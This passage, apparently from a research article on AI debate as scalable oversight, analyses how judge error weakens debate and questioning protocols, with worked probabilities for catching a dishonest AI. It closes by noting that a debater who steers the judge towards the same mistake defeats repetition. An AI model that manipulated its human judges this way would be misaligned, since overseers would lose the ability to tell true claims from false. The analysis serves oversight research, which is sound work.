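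The reply still leaves a human judge, however. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. An oracle gives the same answer, or draws from the same distribution of answers, whenever it receives the same question. If a debater's wording changes the answer, the human is not behaving like an oracle. A protocol could reduce this risk by having a neutral party phrase the final question, but no experiment here measures how well that would work.

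Small questions may also be harder to judge than the proofs suggest. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

To allow for such errors, Zhang and colleagues analyse a protocol in which a person questions a single AI and rejects its claim at the first failed check. Suppose a correctly performed check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person performs each check correctly 90% of the time. With five checks, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most 0.55⁵, or about 5%. But a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of acceptance, even if the AI answers every question adequately. Adding checks makes the person less likely to accept a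 false claim but also gives them more chances to reject a true one. In the simulations, an AI took the person's place, and answers that survived questioning unrevised were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

The same problem affects the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues. In the earlier example with ρ = 4 and depth 3, running 293 debates caught a false answer with 99% probability, and a single loss proved that Alice was dishonest. If the judge independently gets 1% of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice will lose at least one of those debates about 95% of the time, so the protocol would have to count losses instead of treating one as proof. Telling an honest Alice from a dishonest one with 99% confidence would take about 1,500 debates at a 1% error rate, and over 13,000 at 10%. These figures assume the errors are independent. If a debater can steer the judge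 towards the same mistake each time, more repetitions won't help.
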